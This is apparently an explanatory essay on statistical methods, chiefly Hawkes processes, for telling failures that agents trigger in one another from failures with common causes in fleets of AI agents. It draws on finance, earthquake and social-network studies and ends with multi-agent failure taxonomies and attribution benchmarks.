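**Batch logging** has the same effect as packets from an exchange. Suppose a fleet has 12 independent failures a day, and its logger stamps each one with the time of the next upload. If the analyst then scatters simultaneous failures by a few milliseconds, the estimate depends on how often the logger uploads:

| Time between uploads | Estimated n when the true n is 0 |
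|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.02 |
| 1 hour | 0.21 |
| 1 day | 0.92 |

The remedy is to record the time each agent failed rather than the time the log arrived. If the failure times are lost, the analyst can assign each failure a random time within the full interval between uploads, but can then no longer measure triggering within that interval. If the fitted kernel decays in less time than the interval between uploads, it may reflect the timing of the uploads rather than triggering between agents.

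Duplicate records cause a similar error. An agent may log that a tool call failed, and a moment later the orchestrator logs that the agent's task failed. If every failure appears twice, the estimate of n will be 0.5 even if no failure triggers another. The company should merge the two records before fitting anything, unless the orchestrator made a separate mistake.

For agents that act in rounds, time is better measured in rounds than in seconds. In some systems every agent takes a turn and nobody sees the results until the next round, so failures in the same round cannot trigger each other, however close their time stamps are. An exponential kernel is a poor choice here because it is highest immediately after a failure, when triggering is impossible. A better method is to count the failures in each round and relate them to the counts from earlier rounds. Measuring time in rounds also removes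 nights and weekends when the agents are idle, which could otherwise look like slow reactions when fitting a power-law kernel.

Memory files can make an error last for weeks. Suppose each failure directly triggers 0.3 failures within an hour through messages, and another 0.4 over the next six weeks because agents reread faulty notes. The true n is 0.7. An analyst who fits the model to one day of data at a time would estimate n at roughly 0.3 and count most of the failures caused by old notes as background.

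Suppose the company makes its agents reread their notes every hour, and the same 0.4 failures arrive within a day. The estimate climbs towards 0.7, although each failure triggers no more failures than before. A faster model could have the same effect. The company might wrongly conclude that its agents had become more prone to spreading failures.

Fitting several months at once would include the slow failures, but the company has probably changed its models, tasks or number of agents in that time, and those changes can also raise the estimate of n. To measure slow triggering, a record of which notes each agent read before failing is more useful than a longer list of failure times.

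## Common causes that look like triggering

Failures cluster in time when each one makes others more likely, but also when something outside the agents, such as a temporary problem at a provider, makes all of them more likely to fail for a while. A list of failure times can look the same in both cases, even if it is complete and every time stamp is right.

A failure rate that changes from day to day can look like triggering, even when no failure triggers another. Suppose a company counts its agents' failures each day and finds a mean of 20 and a variance of 80. The mean-variance formula gives n = 1 − √(20/80) = 0.5, which would mean that earlier failures triggered half of the total. If failures are independent and their rate is a steady 20 a day, the variance is only 20. But if the rate varies around 20 with a standard deviation of 7.7, that adds 7.7², or about 60, and brings the variance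 to about 80 without any triggering. For example, half the days could be quiet, with 12.3 expected failures, and the other half busy, with 27.7.

Counting by the hour would distinguish these two fleets. If triggering takes only minutes, hourly counts still give an n close to 0.5 for the first fleet. For the second fleet they give 0.06, because the rate doesn't change within a day.

This works only because the triggering is fast and the background changes slowly. The example fleet from earlier has 12 failures a day, n = 0.5 and a kernel that fades at a rate of 1 per hour. A second fleet might fail only because of hidden disturbances, such as provider slowdowns, which strike at random four times a day on average. Each disturbance initially adds 1.5 failures an hour, and this extra rate halves every 1.4 hours, so a disturbance causes three failures on average. The two fleets have the same average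 failure rate and exactly the same autocovariance. Their counts therefore have the same mean and variance in windows of any length, and the mean-variance and autocovariance methods both give n = 0.5 for the second fleet, although it has no triggering. Maximum likelihood uses more information than the timing of pairs of failures and could in principle tell the fleets apart, but only if the analyst fits a model that includes such disturbances.

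### How a moving rate pushes the estimate to 1

Filimonov and Sornette tried this with data from the market they had debated with Hardiman and colleagues. For each trading day from 1998 to 2012, they simulated independent events at that day's actual average rate. They joined the days into two-month records, as Hardiman and colleagues had done, and fitted a Hawkes process to each. Because the events were independent, the true n was zero, but the estimates were close to 1 for most of the 14 years. Residual tests did not reject the fits.

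The estimates came out near 1, rather than at some moderate value, largely because there were so many events. When the daily rate varies by a fixed percentage, its contribution to the variance grows with the square of the mean, while the contribution of independent chance grows only in proportion to the mean. The table keeps the relative swings of the 20-a-day example and changes only the number of failures:

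| Failures per day | Variance of daily counts | Estimated n when the true n is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 6,200 | 0.82 |
| 2,000 | 602,000 | 0.94 |
| 20,000 | 60,020,000 | 0.98 |

The market had more than 7,000 price changes on an average day, and its daily activity varied by a factor of two to five within two months. If a company's fleet grew a hundredfold, its estimate could rise from 0.50 to 0.94 without any triggered failures.

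A change in the amount of triggering during a record also biases the estimate upwards. Filimonov and Sornette joined two simulated records with different values of n and found that the estimate for the combined record was never below the higher value. So if a company replaces its model halfway through a record, it can't assume that the estimate is an average of the values before and after the change.

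The obvious response is to let the background rate vary. In *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) did this with expectation-maximisation, using a statistical criterion to decide how flexible the background should be. They strongly rejected n = 1 for the markets they studied. In *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021) extended the work to euro–dollar prices and the E-mini. With a varying background, the estimate of n depended little on window length and was usually far from 1. Holding the background constant made little difference in windows of up to two hours, but raised the estimate by as much as 0.3 in windows that spanned days.

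This is good evidence against the claim that n was always close to 1. Hardiman and Bouchaud had pointed out that their conclusion holds only if a Hawkes process describes the market exactly. But the re-estimates are not independent, since Sornette took part in the original dispute and co-wrote both papers. They also leave the lower value uncertain, because it depends on how flexible the background is.

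The background rate of earthquakes varies mainly by place. Nandan, Ram and colleagues (2020), in *Is seismicity operating at a critical point?*, fitted the aftershock model twice, first with the same background rate everywhere and then with a rate that could differ from place to place. Letting the rate vary lowered n from 1.15 to 0.45 for the whole globe and from 1.00 to 0.79 for California. The uniform model assumes that background earthquakes are as frequent in the quiet middle of a tectonic plate as along its edge. More earthquakes happen along the edges, and the model therefore counts the excess as triggered.

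Nandan and colleagues confirmed this with a synthetic catalogue in which the true n was 0.45 and about 1,013 background earthquakes occurred each year. The uniform model estimated an n of 1.17 and only 22 background earthquakes a year. The varying model also forecast real earthquakes better in 368 trials, which is stronger evidence than a better fit to past data. The global estimate of 0.45 may still be too low because, as Li and colleagues point out, the global catalogue leaves out earthquakes below magnitude 5, many of which could have triggered others.

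An analyst can easily make the same mistake with agents by giving every agent in a role the same parameters. Suppose nine support agents each fail once a month, and a tenth, which handles the oldest software, fails thirty times. With one shared background rate of about four failures a month, the tenth agent appears to be repeating its own mistakes. Agents in the same role can share triggering parameters, but each should have its own background rate.

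### Bankrupt companies and networks of friends

Economists faced this problem in explaining why companies default in waves. One company's default can hurt its lenders and suppliers, but a recession can also cause many unrelated companies to default. Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007), in *Common Failings*, asked whether observable conditions could explain the waves in the United States between 1979 and 2004. They estimated each company's default risk from information such as interest rates and the company's stock return, then rescaled time by the total risk, much as in a residual test. The defaults still clustered more than independent defaults would have. The extra clustering could have come from contagion or from a shared risk that the estimates left out, and the test could not separate the two.

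*Exploring the Sources of Default Clustering* (Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler, 2018) includes both common causes and contagion in one model. The default rate depended on observed economic conditions, a hidden factor that drifted over time, and a contagion effect that jumped after each default and then faded. Contagion remained important even with the other two included, so triggering does not always disappear when a model allows for common causes. But the result depends on the model having the right form for the hidden factor, which nobody can observe.

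In social networks, a record of who is in contact with whom often doesn't help distinguish triggering from common causes, because people choose their friends. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have been injured, and whose weight then changes because of the injuries. An observer who didn't know about the injuries might conclude that one friend's weight had influenced the other's. Connected people also tend to share surroundings, which can affect all of them.

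Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that whenever similarity affects both who forms ties and how people behave, separating influence from similarity in observational data requires strong assumptions. These assumptions concern either the form of the process or how well the measured traits capture the similarity.

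A company might connect the agents that have its hardest contracts so that they can share notes. If one of them fails on Monday, that is a sign that its work is hard, and its contacts' work is probably hard too. The contacts are therefore more likely to fail on Tuesday, whether or not they read anything it wrote. Adjusting for the contacts' own past failures doesn't fully remove this association, because a few past failures are only a rough guide to how hard the work is.

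Failures that follow the direction of contact aren't proof of triggering either. If the research agent sends messages to the coding agent but never receives any, failures should spread only from the research agent to the coding agent. But if a scheduled job delivers the same corrupted document to the research agent at nine and to the coding agent at ten, the coding agent will always fail after the research agent without being triggered by it. Shalizi and Thomas show more generally that this kind of asymmetry can't establish influence.

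### What agents have in common

AI agents can be far more alike than companies or students, since thousands may run on the same model. Reid and colleagues list cascading failures separately from "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail together. Every multi-agent arrangement in their guide is exposed to both dangers, so an analyst can rarely rule out either from the system's design.

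Different models also share many mistakes. The earlier figure of 60% agreement when both models were wrong comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. Using models from several providers therefore does less to prevent shared mistakes as the models improve.

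Later tests point the same way:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the 91% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions.
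- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average correlation of 0.46 between 15 models' failures on a mix of standard tests. It was 0.53 for models from the same family and still 0.46 for models from different ones.

These tests give every model the same question. Two agents with the same blind spot will fail together if the same difficult input reaches both, such as invoices in a supplier's new layout, but will fail at unrelated times if their tasks are unrelated.

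When that does happen, even a weak correlation is enough to mislead. Suppose 200 agents all attempt the same task once a day, each with a 10% chance of failing. The mean is 20 failures a day. A correlation of just 0.017 between any two agents' failures raises the variance to 80, which makes the estimated n 0.5. At Chen's figure of 0.46, the estimate would be 0.89. Real fleets divide up their work, so the effect should usually be smaller, but the correlation could be far below 0.46 and still exceed 0.017.

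In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a common cause. They simulated a market in which language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With ordinary commentary, the models kept the price closer to the asset's true value than the random traders did on their own. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market with only language models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The models could still influence one another through the effect of their trades on the price, but each one received the false commentary directly. An analyst who had only a log of bad trades would see a dense cluster and could easily mistake it for contagion.

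Agents can share more than a model, and each kind of shared condition can imitate triggering in its own way:

| What the agents share | How it can resemble triggering | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| A model | After an update, agents fail one by one as a certain kind of task reaches them | Model version for every run |
| A provider | A slowdown causes a burst of failures that fades as the service recovers | Errors and delays on regular test requests |
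| A prompt template | Agents load a faulty edit when they next start, so failures spread through the fleet over days | Template version for every run |
| An attacker | The same malicious message reaches one agent after another | Source and text of outside inputs |

Failures caused by an attacker are tricky to classify. If an attacker sends a malicious message to fifty agents regardless of what happens, the failures have a common cause. If the attacker tries it on one agent and goes on to the others only because it worked, the later failures count as triggered because they would not have happened without the first, even though the agents never communicated. Cutting the links between agents would not prevent these later failures, but detecting the first one quickly might.

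### Measuring the common cause

The most direct remedy is to measure the shared conditions and let the background rate depend on them:

λ(t) = μe^(γX(t)) + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

X(t) is the measured condition, such as the provider's error rate, and γ sets how strongly it affects the background. If γ is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary model. *Hawkes process with a diffusion-driven baseline* (2025) proves that, when a randomly moving covariate drives the background, maximum likelihood recovers the parameters from a long enough record. It also provides tests of whether the covariate matters. The proofs assume the covariate changes continuously, so they do not directly cover a provider that switches abruptly between working and being down.

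In the opening example, a company that knew which days were quiet and which were busy would find almost no excess variance within either group, and would correctly estimate n at about zero. If it had only imperfect measurements of the conditions, and these explained half of the variance in the daily rate, the estimate would fall only from 0.50 to 0.37. Even if they explained 90%, it would still be 0.12. So the clusters that remain after accounting for a significant covariate may not come from triggering.

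The company also has to choose conditions that its agents' failures don't affect. The number of new customer requests is a better measure of workload than the length of the task queue, because failed tasks go back into the queue. If one agent's failure lengthens the queue and the extra load makes another agent fail, a model that includes queue length as a background condition will count the second failure as a background event. The provider's error rate has the same problem if retries from a large fleet help overload the provider, so outage reports from unrelated users are a useful check.

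Adjusting for measured conditions can account for fast common causes, which is its main advantage over the other remedies. For example, on 18 September 2007, the US central bank cut interest rates by more than investors expected, and trading jumped within moments. Hardiman and colleagues had adjusted for the usual pattern of activity over the day. Filimonov and Sornette object that this method counts much of such a jump as triggered, because the jump isn't part of the usual pattern. A simple marker for the time of the announcement would have accounted for most of it.

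### Letting the background vary

Often nobody knows what the common cause was, let alone measured it. The analyst can then let the background rate change every so often and estimate each level from the failures themselves. The difficulty is deciding how often. Lee shows how much depends on this with one month of Intel price changes, refitted with six different backgrounds:

| Background level changes | Estimated n | Time scale of the slowest effect | Direct triggering within one second |
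|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 minutes | 0.18 | 5 seconds | 0.100 |
| Every 10 minutes | 0.27 | 18 seconds | 0.102 |
| Every 30 minutes | 0.44 | 46 seconds | 0.103 |
| Every 60 minutes | 0.51 | 64 seconds | 0.103 |
| Every 110 minutes | 0.59 | 83 seconds | 0.103 |
| Once a day | 0.74 | 134 seconds | 0.103 |

The same price changes give a triggered share of 18% or 74%, depending on how flexible the model's background rate is. A flexible background rate accounts for clustering over a few minutes that the triggering kernel would otherwise account for. Herrera-Marín found the same difficulty in telling slow triggering from extra background events.

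Analysts usually choose how often the background level changes by using an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two standard criteria give different results here. The Akaike criterion (AIC) selects a new level every 30 minutes, which gives n = 0.44, and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) selects one level a day, which gives n = 0.74. AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter, while BIC adds the logarithm of the number of events, which is nearly 10 here. This difference matters because finer backgrounds have many more parameters. A five-minute background needs about 1,450 levels for the month, compared with 22 for a daily one.

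Lee repeated the exercise for eight stocks in two different months, and n rose with the length of the background interval in all 16 cases, so Intel was not unusual. BIC selected one of the two coarsest backgrounds every time, while AIC selected one of the two finest in nine cases. Wheatley and colleagues relied on BIC, which leads to the higher estimates in Lee's data. With one background level a day, those estimates were still only between 0.64 and 0.88, so Lee's results also give no support to a value of 1. But choosing the background by such a criterion could give either 0.44 or 0.74 for the same month, so it can't establish what the share is.

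**A background that is too flexible** causes the opposite error, in which real triggering is counted as background. In the opening example, suppose the analyst gives every day its own background level. These levels can then account for all the differences between the daily counts, so the counts provide no evidence of triggering in either fleet, even the one where half the failures were triggered. Lee measured a milder version of this error by simulating data with a known n from the model with 30-minute levels, then refitting the model to that data. The new estimates of n were about 0.06 too low on average.

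This remedy is limited because agents' logs contain much less data than a month of stock prices. At 20 failures a day, a month of logs has about 600 failures, fewer than the 720 parameters needed to give each hour its own background level. Daily levels are feasible but can't follow a provider outage that lasts an hour, so the failures it causes would still be attributed to the triggering kernel.

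Forecasting helps less with agent failures than it did with earthquakes. Places with many background earthquakes in one decade mostly have many in the next, so Nandan and colleagues could test their map on new data. A background level fitted to last Tuesday's failures doesn't help predict next Tuesday's. The analyst can forecast with regular patterns, such as office hours, or with measured conditions, but not with levels that only track past bursts.

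Lee's recommendation to report only fast triggering assumes that common causes change slowly and that triggering is quick. Lee acknowledges that the stable one-second figures in the table support this assumption but don't prove it, and that short bursts in the data violate it. The assumption is much riskier for agents. An outage can stop a hundred agents within a second, and neither 5-minute nor daily levels would remove those failures from the one-second figure. That figure would also miss slow triggering through shared notes.

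### Adding a hidden factor

The third remedy, which Azizpour and colleagues used for defaults, is to add an unobserved rate that rises and falls at random. The analyst estimates the size and speed of this variation along with the rest of the model, which takes far fewer parameters than estimating a separate level for every hour. Nagaraj and Lee's model of agent fleets also combines a common shock with contagion.

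Analysts separate the hidden factor from triggering by assuming that a failure makes the failure rate jump at once, whereas the hidden factor usually drifts. This is reasonable for an economy sliding into recession but often wrong for agents, because outages and faulty updates start suddenly. In the fleet with four hidden disturbances a day, for example, the rate jumps and then fades, just as it would after a triggering failure. A drifting factor would miss much of the jump, and the model would attribute the missed part to triggering. If the analyst allows the hidden factor to jump as well, the two explanations become very hard to separate.

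A single hidden factor may also be too few to explain shared failures. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A model with one hidden factor, matched to the correlations between pairs of models, predicted 2.1%. Allowing every pair its own correlation raised this only to 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and the uncertainty range for the ratio of the observed to the predicted rate is 1.7 to 3.4, but the shortfall is probably real. On some problems, all the models seem to fail together in a way that pairwise correlations do not capture. In a fleet of agents, more agents would then fail together on the worst days than the single-factor model predicts, and the excess could look like a runaway cascade.

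The three remedies work best together, with measured conditions accounting for known sudden causes and a moderately flexible background or a hidden factor accounting for slow ones. The company should report how much the estimate changes between them. If n is 0.5 with a constant background and 0.45 with all the corrections, slow or measured common causes probably explain little of the clustering. If it drops to 0.1, they may explain most of it, or the corrections may have absorbed real triggering. Even the lowest estimate isn't a guaranteed minimum, because a sudden cause that nobody measured can still inflate it. Failure times alone can't rule out such a cause, but a company that can choose at random which agents receive a faulty input has a stronger remedy, because no common cause can influence a random choice.

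## Judging the origin of a burst from its shape

The methods so far use a whole record to detect triggering. Another approach is to examine how a single burst of events began. A burst caused by an outside shock peaks abruptly and then decays, whereas one that grew from within builds up before its peak.

Sornette's *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises* illustrates this with two books on Amazon. In June 2002, one jumped from a sales rank in the 2,000s to sixth place in less than 12 hours, just after the New York Times recommended it. The other had no such publicity. Its sales rose gradually to a peak later that month and then fell about as gradually, with the rise and fall together taking about four months.

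### Why the decays differ

Sornette and co-workers derive the shapes from a Hawkes process with a power-law kernel, φ(t) ∝ 1/t^(1 + θ), with θ between 0 and 1. The Omori law for aftershocks has this form. K(t) is the average rate of events that one event triggers, directly or indirectly, a time t later. The extra activity after an outside shock follows K(t).

The Laplace transform φ̂(s) is roughly the number of direct children that have arrived by time 1/s. For this kernel it is about n(1 − (as)^θ) when s is small, where a is proportional to the shortest delay. Adding up the generations gives

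K̂(s) = φ̂(s) + φ̂(s)² + … = φ̂(s)/(1 − φ̂(s))

The denominator is about 1 − n + n(as)^θ. If n is well below 1, the constant term dominates and K decays like the kernel, as 1/t^(1 + θ). If n is close to 1, the second term dominates at first, so K̂(s) is proportional to 1/s^θ and K decays more slowly, as 1/t^(1 − θ). K then switches to the faster decay after a time proportional to 1/(1 − n)^(1/θ).

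Internal growth has no single large shock. The peak is high because many small disturbances happened to add up. Sornette and Helmstetter, in *Endogeneous Versus Exogeneous Shocks in Systems with Memory*, show that the average extra activity at a time t from such a peak is proportional to

∫₀^∞ K(t + u) K(u) du

The expected shape of an internally grown burst follows the autocovariance, which is the same forwards and backwards in time, so the build-up mirrors the decay. Near the critical point, the two factors of K contribute t^(−2(1 − θ)) and the integration adds one power of t, which gives 1/t^(1 − 2θ), provided θ is below 0.5. Far from the critical point, internal growth produces only random fluctuations.

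| Origin of the burst | Build-up | Decay exponent | With θ = 0.4 | Extra activity on day 10, relative to day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, far from critical | None | 1 + θ | 1.4 | 4% |
| Outside shock, near critical | None | 1 − θ | 0.6 | 25% |
| Internal growth, near critical | Mirrors the decay | 1 − 2θ | 0.2 | 63% |

Far from the critical point, most events that follow a shock are ones it triggered directly, so activity decays the way the kernel does. Near the critical point, those events trigger others, each after its own delay, so the activity lasts longer. Bursts that grow internally fade most slowly because the disturbances behind the peak have different ages, and under a power law older effects fade more slowly. With θ = 0.4, an effect that is one hour old takes about two more hours to halve, while one that is ten hours old takes about 22.

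The decay of a burst helps identify its origin only for some kernels. Sornette and Helmstetter show that with exponential relaxation, the decay has the same form for both origins, so only the build-up distinguishes them.

A build-up is evidence that a burst accumulated gradually, but not that its events triggered one another. The formula for the build-up depends only on the autocovariance, and the fleet with hidden disturbances in the previous section had the same autocovariance as a fleet with real triggering. Sornette and Helmstetter also allow the small disturbances to come from outside.

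### Half a million bursts of video views

Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, looked for these shapes in the daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% of the videos had little activity or views that looked random. The other 10%, about 500,000 videos, had bursts.

They sorted the bursts into three groups by the share of a video's total views that fell on its busiest day, which was above 80%, between 20% and 80%, or below 20%. They used this measure because the model predicts a large share after an outside shock far from the critical point and a small share after internal growth. The most common decay exponents in the three groups were 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2, respectively, all consistent with θ = 0.4. They do not report how many of the 500,000 videos fell into each group.

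The agreement is partly built in, because a video that loses its viewers quickly has more of its views on the busiest day. The build-up before the peak is a better test, because the sorting does not guarantee the result. Videos with a decay exponent near 0.2 had grown much more before their peak than the others, as the model predicts. A companion paper, *Viral, Quality, and Junk Videos on YouTube* (Crane and Sornette, 2008), compared videos that YouTube's editors had put on the front page with videos that reached the "most viewed today" list. Only the second group showed a clear build-up.

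In *Hawkes process as a model of social interactions*, Mitchell and Cates (2009) checked the exponents by fitting the decay in 700 simulated runs, each started with a shock of 5,000 views. The fitted exponents varied far less than in the YouTube data, so the Hawkes model leaves much of the real variation unexplained. Fits that included the period just after the peak gave an exponent of about 1 when the true value was 1.4, because even a system far from critical decays more slowly at first.

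Sorting bursts by their busiest day worked perfectly in the simulations, but every simulated burst came from an outside shock. The result therefore shows that the method can detect whether a system is near the critical point, but not that it can detect whether a burst came from outside.

### Price jumps labelled by news

Testing whether a burst's shape reveals its origin requires independent evidence of the origin. Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021) used news as that evidence in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*. They found 258,671 jumps in the minute-by-minute prices of 300 New York stocks from 2015 to the start of 2020. A jump was a one-minute move more than about four times the usual size for that stock and time of day. They then grouped jumps that came close together.

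A group counted as news-related if it began from one minute before to four minutes after a burst of Bloomberg stories that named the company in their titles. The minute before allows for traders who saw the news early and for differences between clocks. The researchers dropped groups that overlapped with jumps in more than 30 other stocks, because economic news could have caused those without naming any company. Of the remaining 106,680 groups, only 1,073 (1%) were news-related.

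The average shapes resembled the predictions. Without news, price swings began to grow up to 75 minutes before the first jump and afterwards faded with an exponent of 0.40. With news, they hardly grew beforehand and faded with an exponent of 0.68. Both exponents fit a θ of about 0.3, since 1 − 2θ is then 0.4 and 1 − θ is 0.7. However, the jumps without news were not quite symmetric, as activity was higher after the jump than before it. One possible explanation in the paper is that outside information missing from the news database caused some of these jumps.

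Individual bursts were much harder to classify. Marcaccioli and colleagues kept groups of at least two jumps with an acceptable fit, which left 321 with news and 5,461 without. Their model used the exponents before and after the jump and the asymmetry between the two sides to predict whether a burst was news-related. On unseen bursts, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.72, meaning that for a random pair with one burst of each kind, the model scores the news-related one higher 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

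That is informative, but not enough to label single bursts when one kind is rare. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags two-thirds of the news-related bursts also flags about a third of the others. It would flag about 210 news-related bursts and 1,800 others, so about nine in ten flagged bursts would be unrelated to news.

### Later refinements

Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024), in *Riding Wavelets*, dropped both the labels and the power-law fits, which had worked for only about 5,000 jumps. They described each of 37,452 jumps by wavelet coefficients, which measure how a signal changes over short and long periods, and looked for the combinations of coefficients that varied most. The main combination again measured the asymmetry between activity before and after the jump. It also revealed a third shape, which they call anticipatory, with most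 of the activity before the jump. This shape could come from internal growth that stops abruptly, or from a scheduled announcement that traders prepared for and then found uninteresting.

About half of the jumps looked external by their shape, yet only 4.3% came within three minutes of a news item. Aubrun and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to jumps that hit a whole sector at once, which the 2021 study had left out. Some of these sector-wide jumps may have had an outside cause that the news feed missed. Others may have started when one stock jumped for internal reasons and surprised traders in the other stocks, where the resulting jumps look like responses to an outside shock.

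The origin of a symmetric burst can be equally ambiguous. In *Fuji*, Anchuri (2026) measured 656 surges in demand on a blockchain used for trading, where every transaction is public. The median surge rose and fell almost symmetrically, with a fast part lasting minutes and a slow part lasting hours. Even so, a model in which outside events set off cascades explained when surges arrived somewhat better than self-excitation did. Up to 38% of the slow rise came from the daily cycle of trading.

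Another refinement is to fit two models to the timing of every event and choose the one that fits better. In *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, n temporarily rises above 1 in one model, and the background rate rises in the other. In simulations where only the background rate rose, the method wrongly attributed the burst to triggering less than 1% of the time. But that result depends on knowing how long triggering lasts, and a wrong value can make an outside surge look internal.

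Filimonov and Sornette also looked at n around two sudden market falls in 2010. They found that n stayed constant around the fall of 27 April, which they took as a sign of an outside cause, but changed around the crash of 6 May.

### Applying it to agent failures

Most bursts of agent failures contain too few failures to estimate a decay exponent precisely. Suppose 30 failures occur between 1 and 100 minutes after a peak, and the true exponent is 0.6. Even if the failures were independent, the 95% interval for the estimate would run from about 0.3 to 0.9, and clustering would make it wider. In Sornette and Helmstetter's simulations, single sequences of about 100 events fluctuated heavily, and the predicted exponents became clear only when 50 sequences were averaged.

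A build-up is easier to detect. A fleet with 12 failures a day would average one every two hours, so ten in the two hours before a peak would stand out. But the log needs a fine enough time scale to show the build-up. If failures spread between agents for 20 minutes before the peak and the company counts them by the hour, the burst will look abrupt and the company will blame an outside shock.

An outside shock that arrives gradually causes the opposite mistake. Suppose a company installs a faulty software version on 2 of its agents, then on 20, 100 and finally 200, and each updated agent fails once every ten hours on average. Failures climb from 0.2 an hour to 2, 10 and 20. If the company withdraws the version in the same steps, the burst is almost perfectly symmetric, although no failure triggered another. Dividing by the number of updated agents reveals the cause, because the rate for each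 one stays at 0.1 failures an hour. If failures had triggered others, they would probably also have affected agents that still ran the old version.

Triggered failures can also look like an outside shock. If an orchestrating agent mistakenly sends the wrong instruction to 100 agents at once, their failures form an abrupt peak with no build-up. All 100 are triggered events, but a shape-based method would classify the burst as external. Aubrun and colleagues found the same problem with stocks, and it is likely to be common among agents because one agent can instruct many others within seconds.

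Even a perfect classifier would not give the triggered share, because events in the same burst can have different origins. If an outage causes ten failures directly and n is 0.9, those ten lead to another 90 on average, so 90% of the failures are triggered even though the burst had an external cause. The method also ignores every failure outside a burst.

### Status logs and release dates as labels

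A company can still use outside records as Marcaccioli and colleagues used news. These include providers' status logs, independent outage trackers, and the dates of model releases and the company's own software updates. For example, Claude had problems that began at 09:50 UTC on 23 November 2026, so the company could label a burst as external if it began among its Claude agents between 09:40 and 10:00. The window should open before the official start because a provider may notice a problem after its customers do.

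Agents that use other providers are a useful comparison. If they failed at the same time as the Claude agents and do not depend on the Claude agents' work, something other than Claude's problems probably caused the burst.

The window has to be short, or bursts will match outside events by chance. With 30 incidents a month and a 20-minute window for each, about 1.4% of unrelated bursts would match an incident. Chance matches are more common with release dates if updates roll out slowly. Five updates a month that take four days each, without overlapping, would cover two-thirds of the month. For slow rollouts, the company needs to know when each agent received the update.

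The company can then check whether shape predicts the labels in its own fleet before using it to judge unlabelled bursts. With 30 labelled bursts and 100 unlabelled ones, an AUC of 0.73 would have a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.84, so the company would have to wait for more bursts to get a precise estimate. An unlabelled burst is not necessarily internal, since status logs omit corrupted documents, attackers and many other external causes. If an unlabelled burst has a similar shape to the labelled ones, the company has good reason to look for a cause missing from the logs.

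Outside records can serve as model inputs as well as labels for bursts. *Expecting to be HIP* (2016) feeds the recorded discussion of a video on other sites into a Hawkes model as its outside input, then estimates how strongly the audience amplifies that input. *Catching a viral video* (Broxton, Interian and Wattenhofer, 2011) instead uses the source of each view, separating views that came through an emailed link or Facebook from those that came through YouTube's related videos. Records like these give the origin of every event, so an analyst can find the share from each origin by counting.

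## Tracing and seeding failures in teams of AI agents

Unlike a seismologist studying aftershocks, a company can often test whether one agent's failure caused another by restarting a run from a saved point with one step changed. An analyst can also sometimes trace one failure to another in the company's logs of agents' messages and tool calls. Another method is to plant an error and track where it spreads.

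### Sorting failures by type

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a list of 14 failure types, called MAST, and applies it to 1,642 traces (logs of whole runs) from seven multi-agent frameworks. Human experts agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model that applied the same labels reached 0.77.

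About 32% of the failures came under "inter-agent misalignment". The category describes what a failure looks like, not what caused it, so 32% is not the share of failures that agents trigger in one another. For example, 13.2 of the 32 percentage points are cases in which an agent's action does not match its own reasoning, which can happen when no other agent has failed.

Triggered failures also appear in other categories. The coding agent in the opening example communicated normally and did what it was asked, but relied on a false figure. An annotator would probably label this a failure to verify. MAST's labels do not include which earlier failure, if any, triggered each one, so regrouping them cannot show what share of failures were triggered.

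High agreement means that annotators recognise the same type of failure, not that they know its cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label based on a finished log can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. They point out that MAST itself reports frequent verification failures in successful runs too.

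### Finding the step that went wrong

Automated failure attribution comes closer to identifying causes. A program reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and the step responsible. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and they attribute the failure to the earliest such error. Their benchmark, Who&When, has 184 labelled failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. The best accuracy among the three automated methods tested was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

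Part of the difficulty was missing evidence. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it had been given to read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems, with the inputs included and the software needed to rerun each case:

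| Evidence available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and reruns | 67% | 33% |

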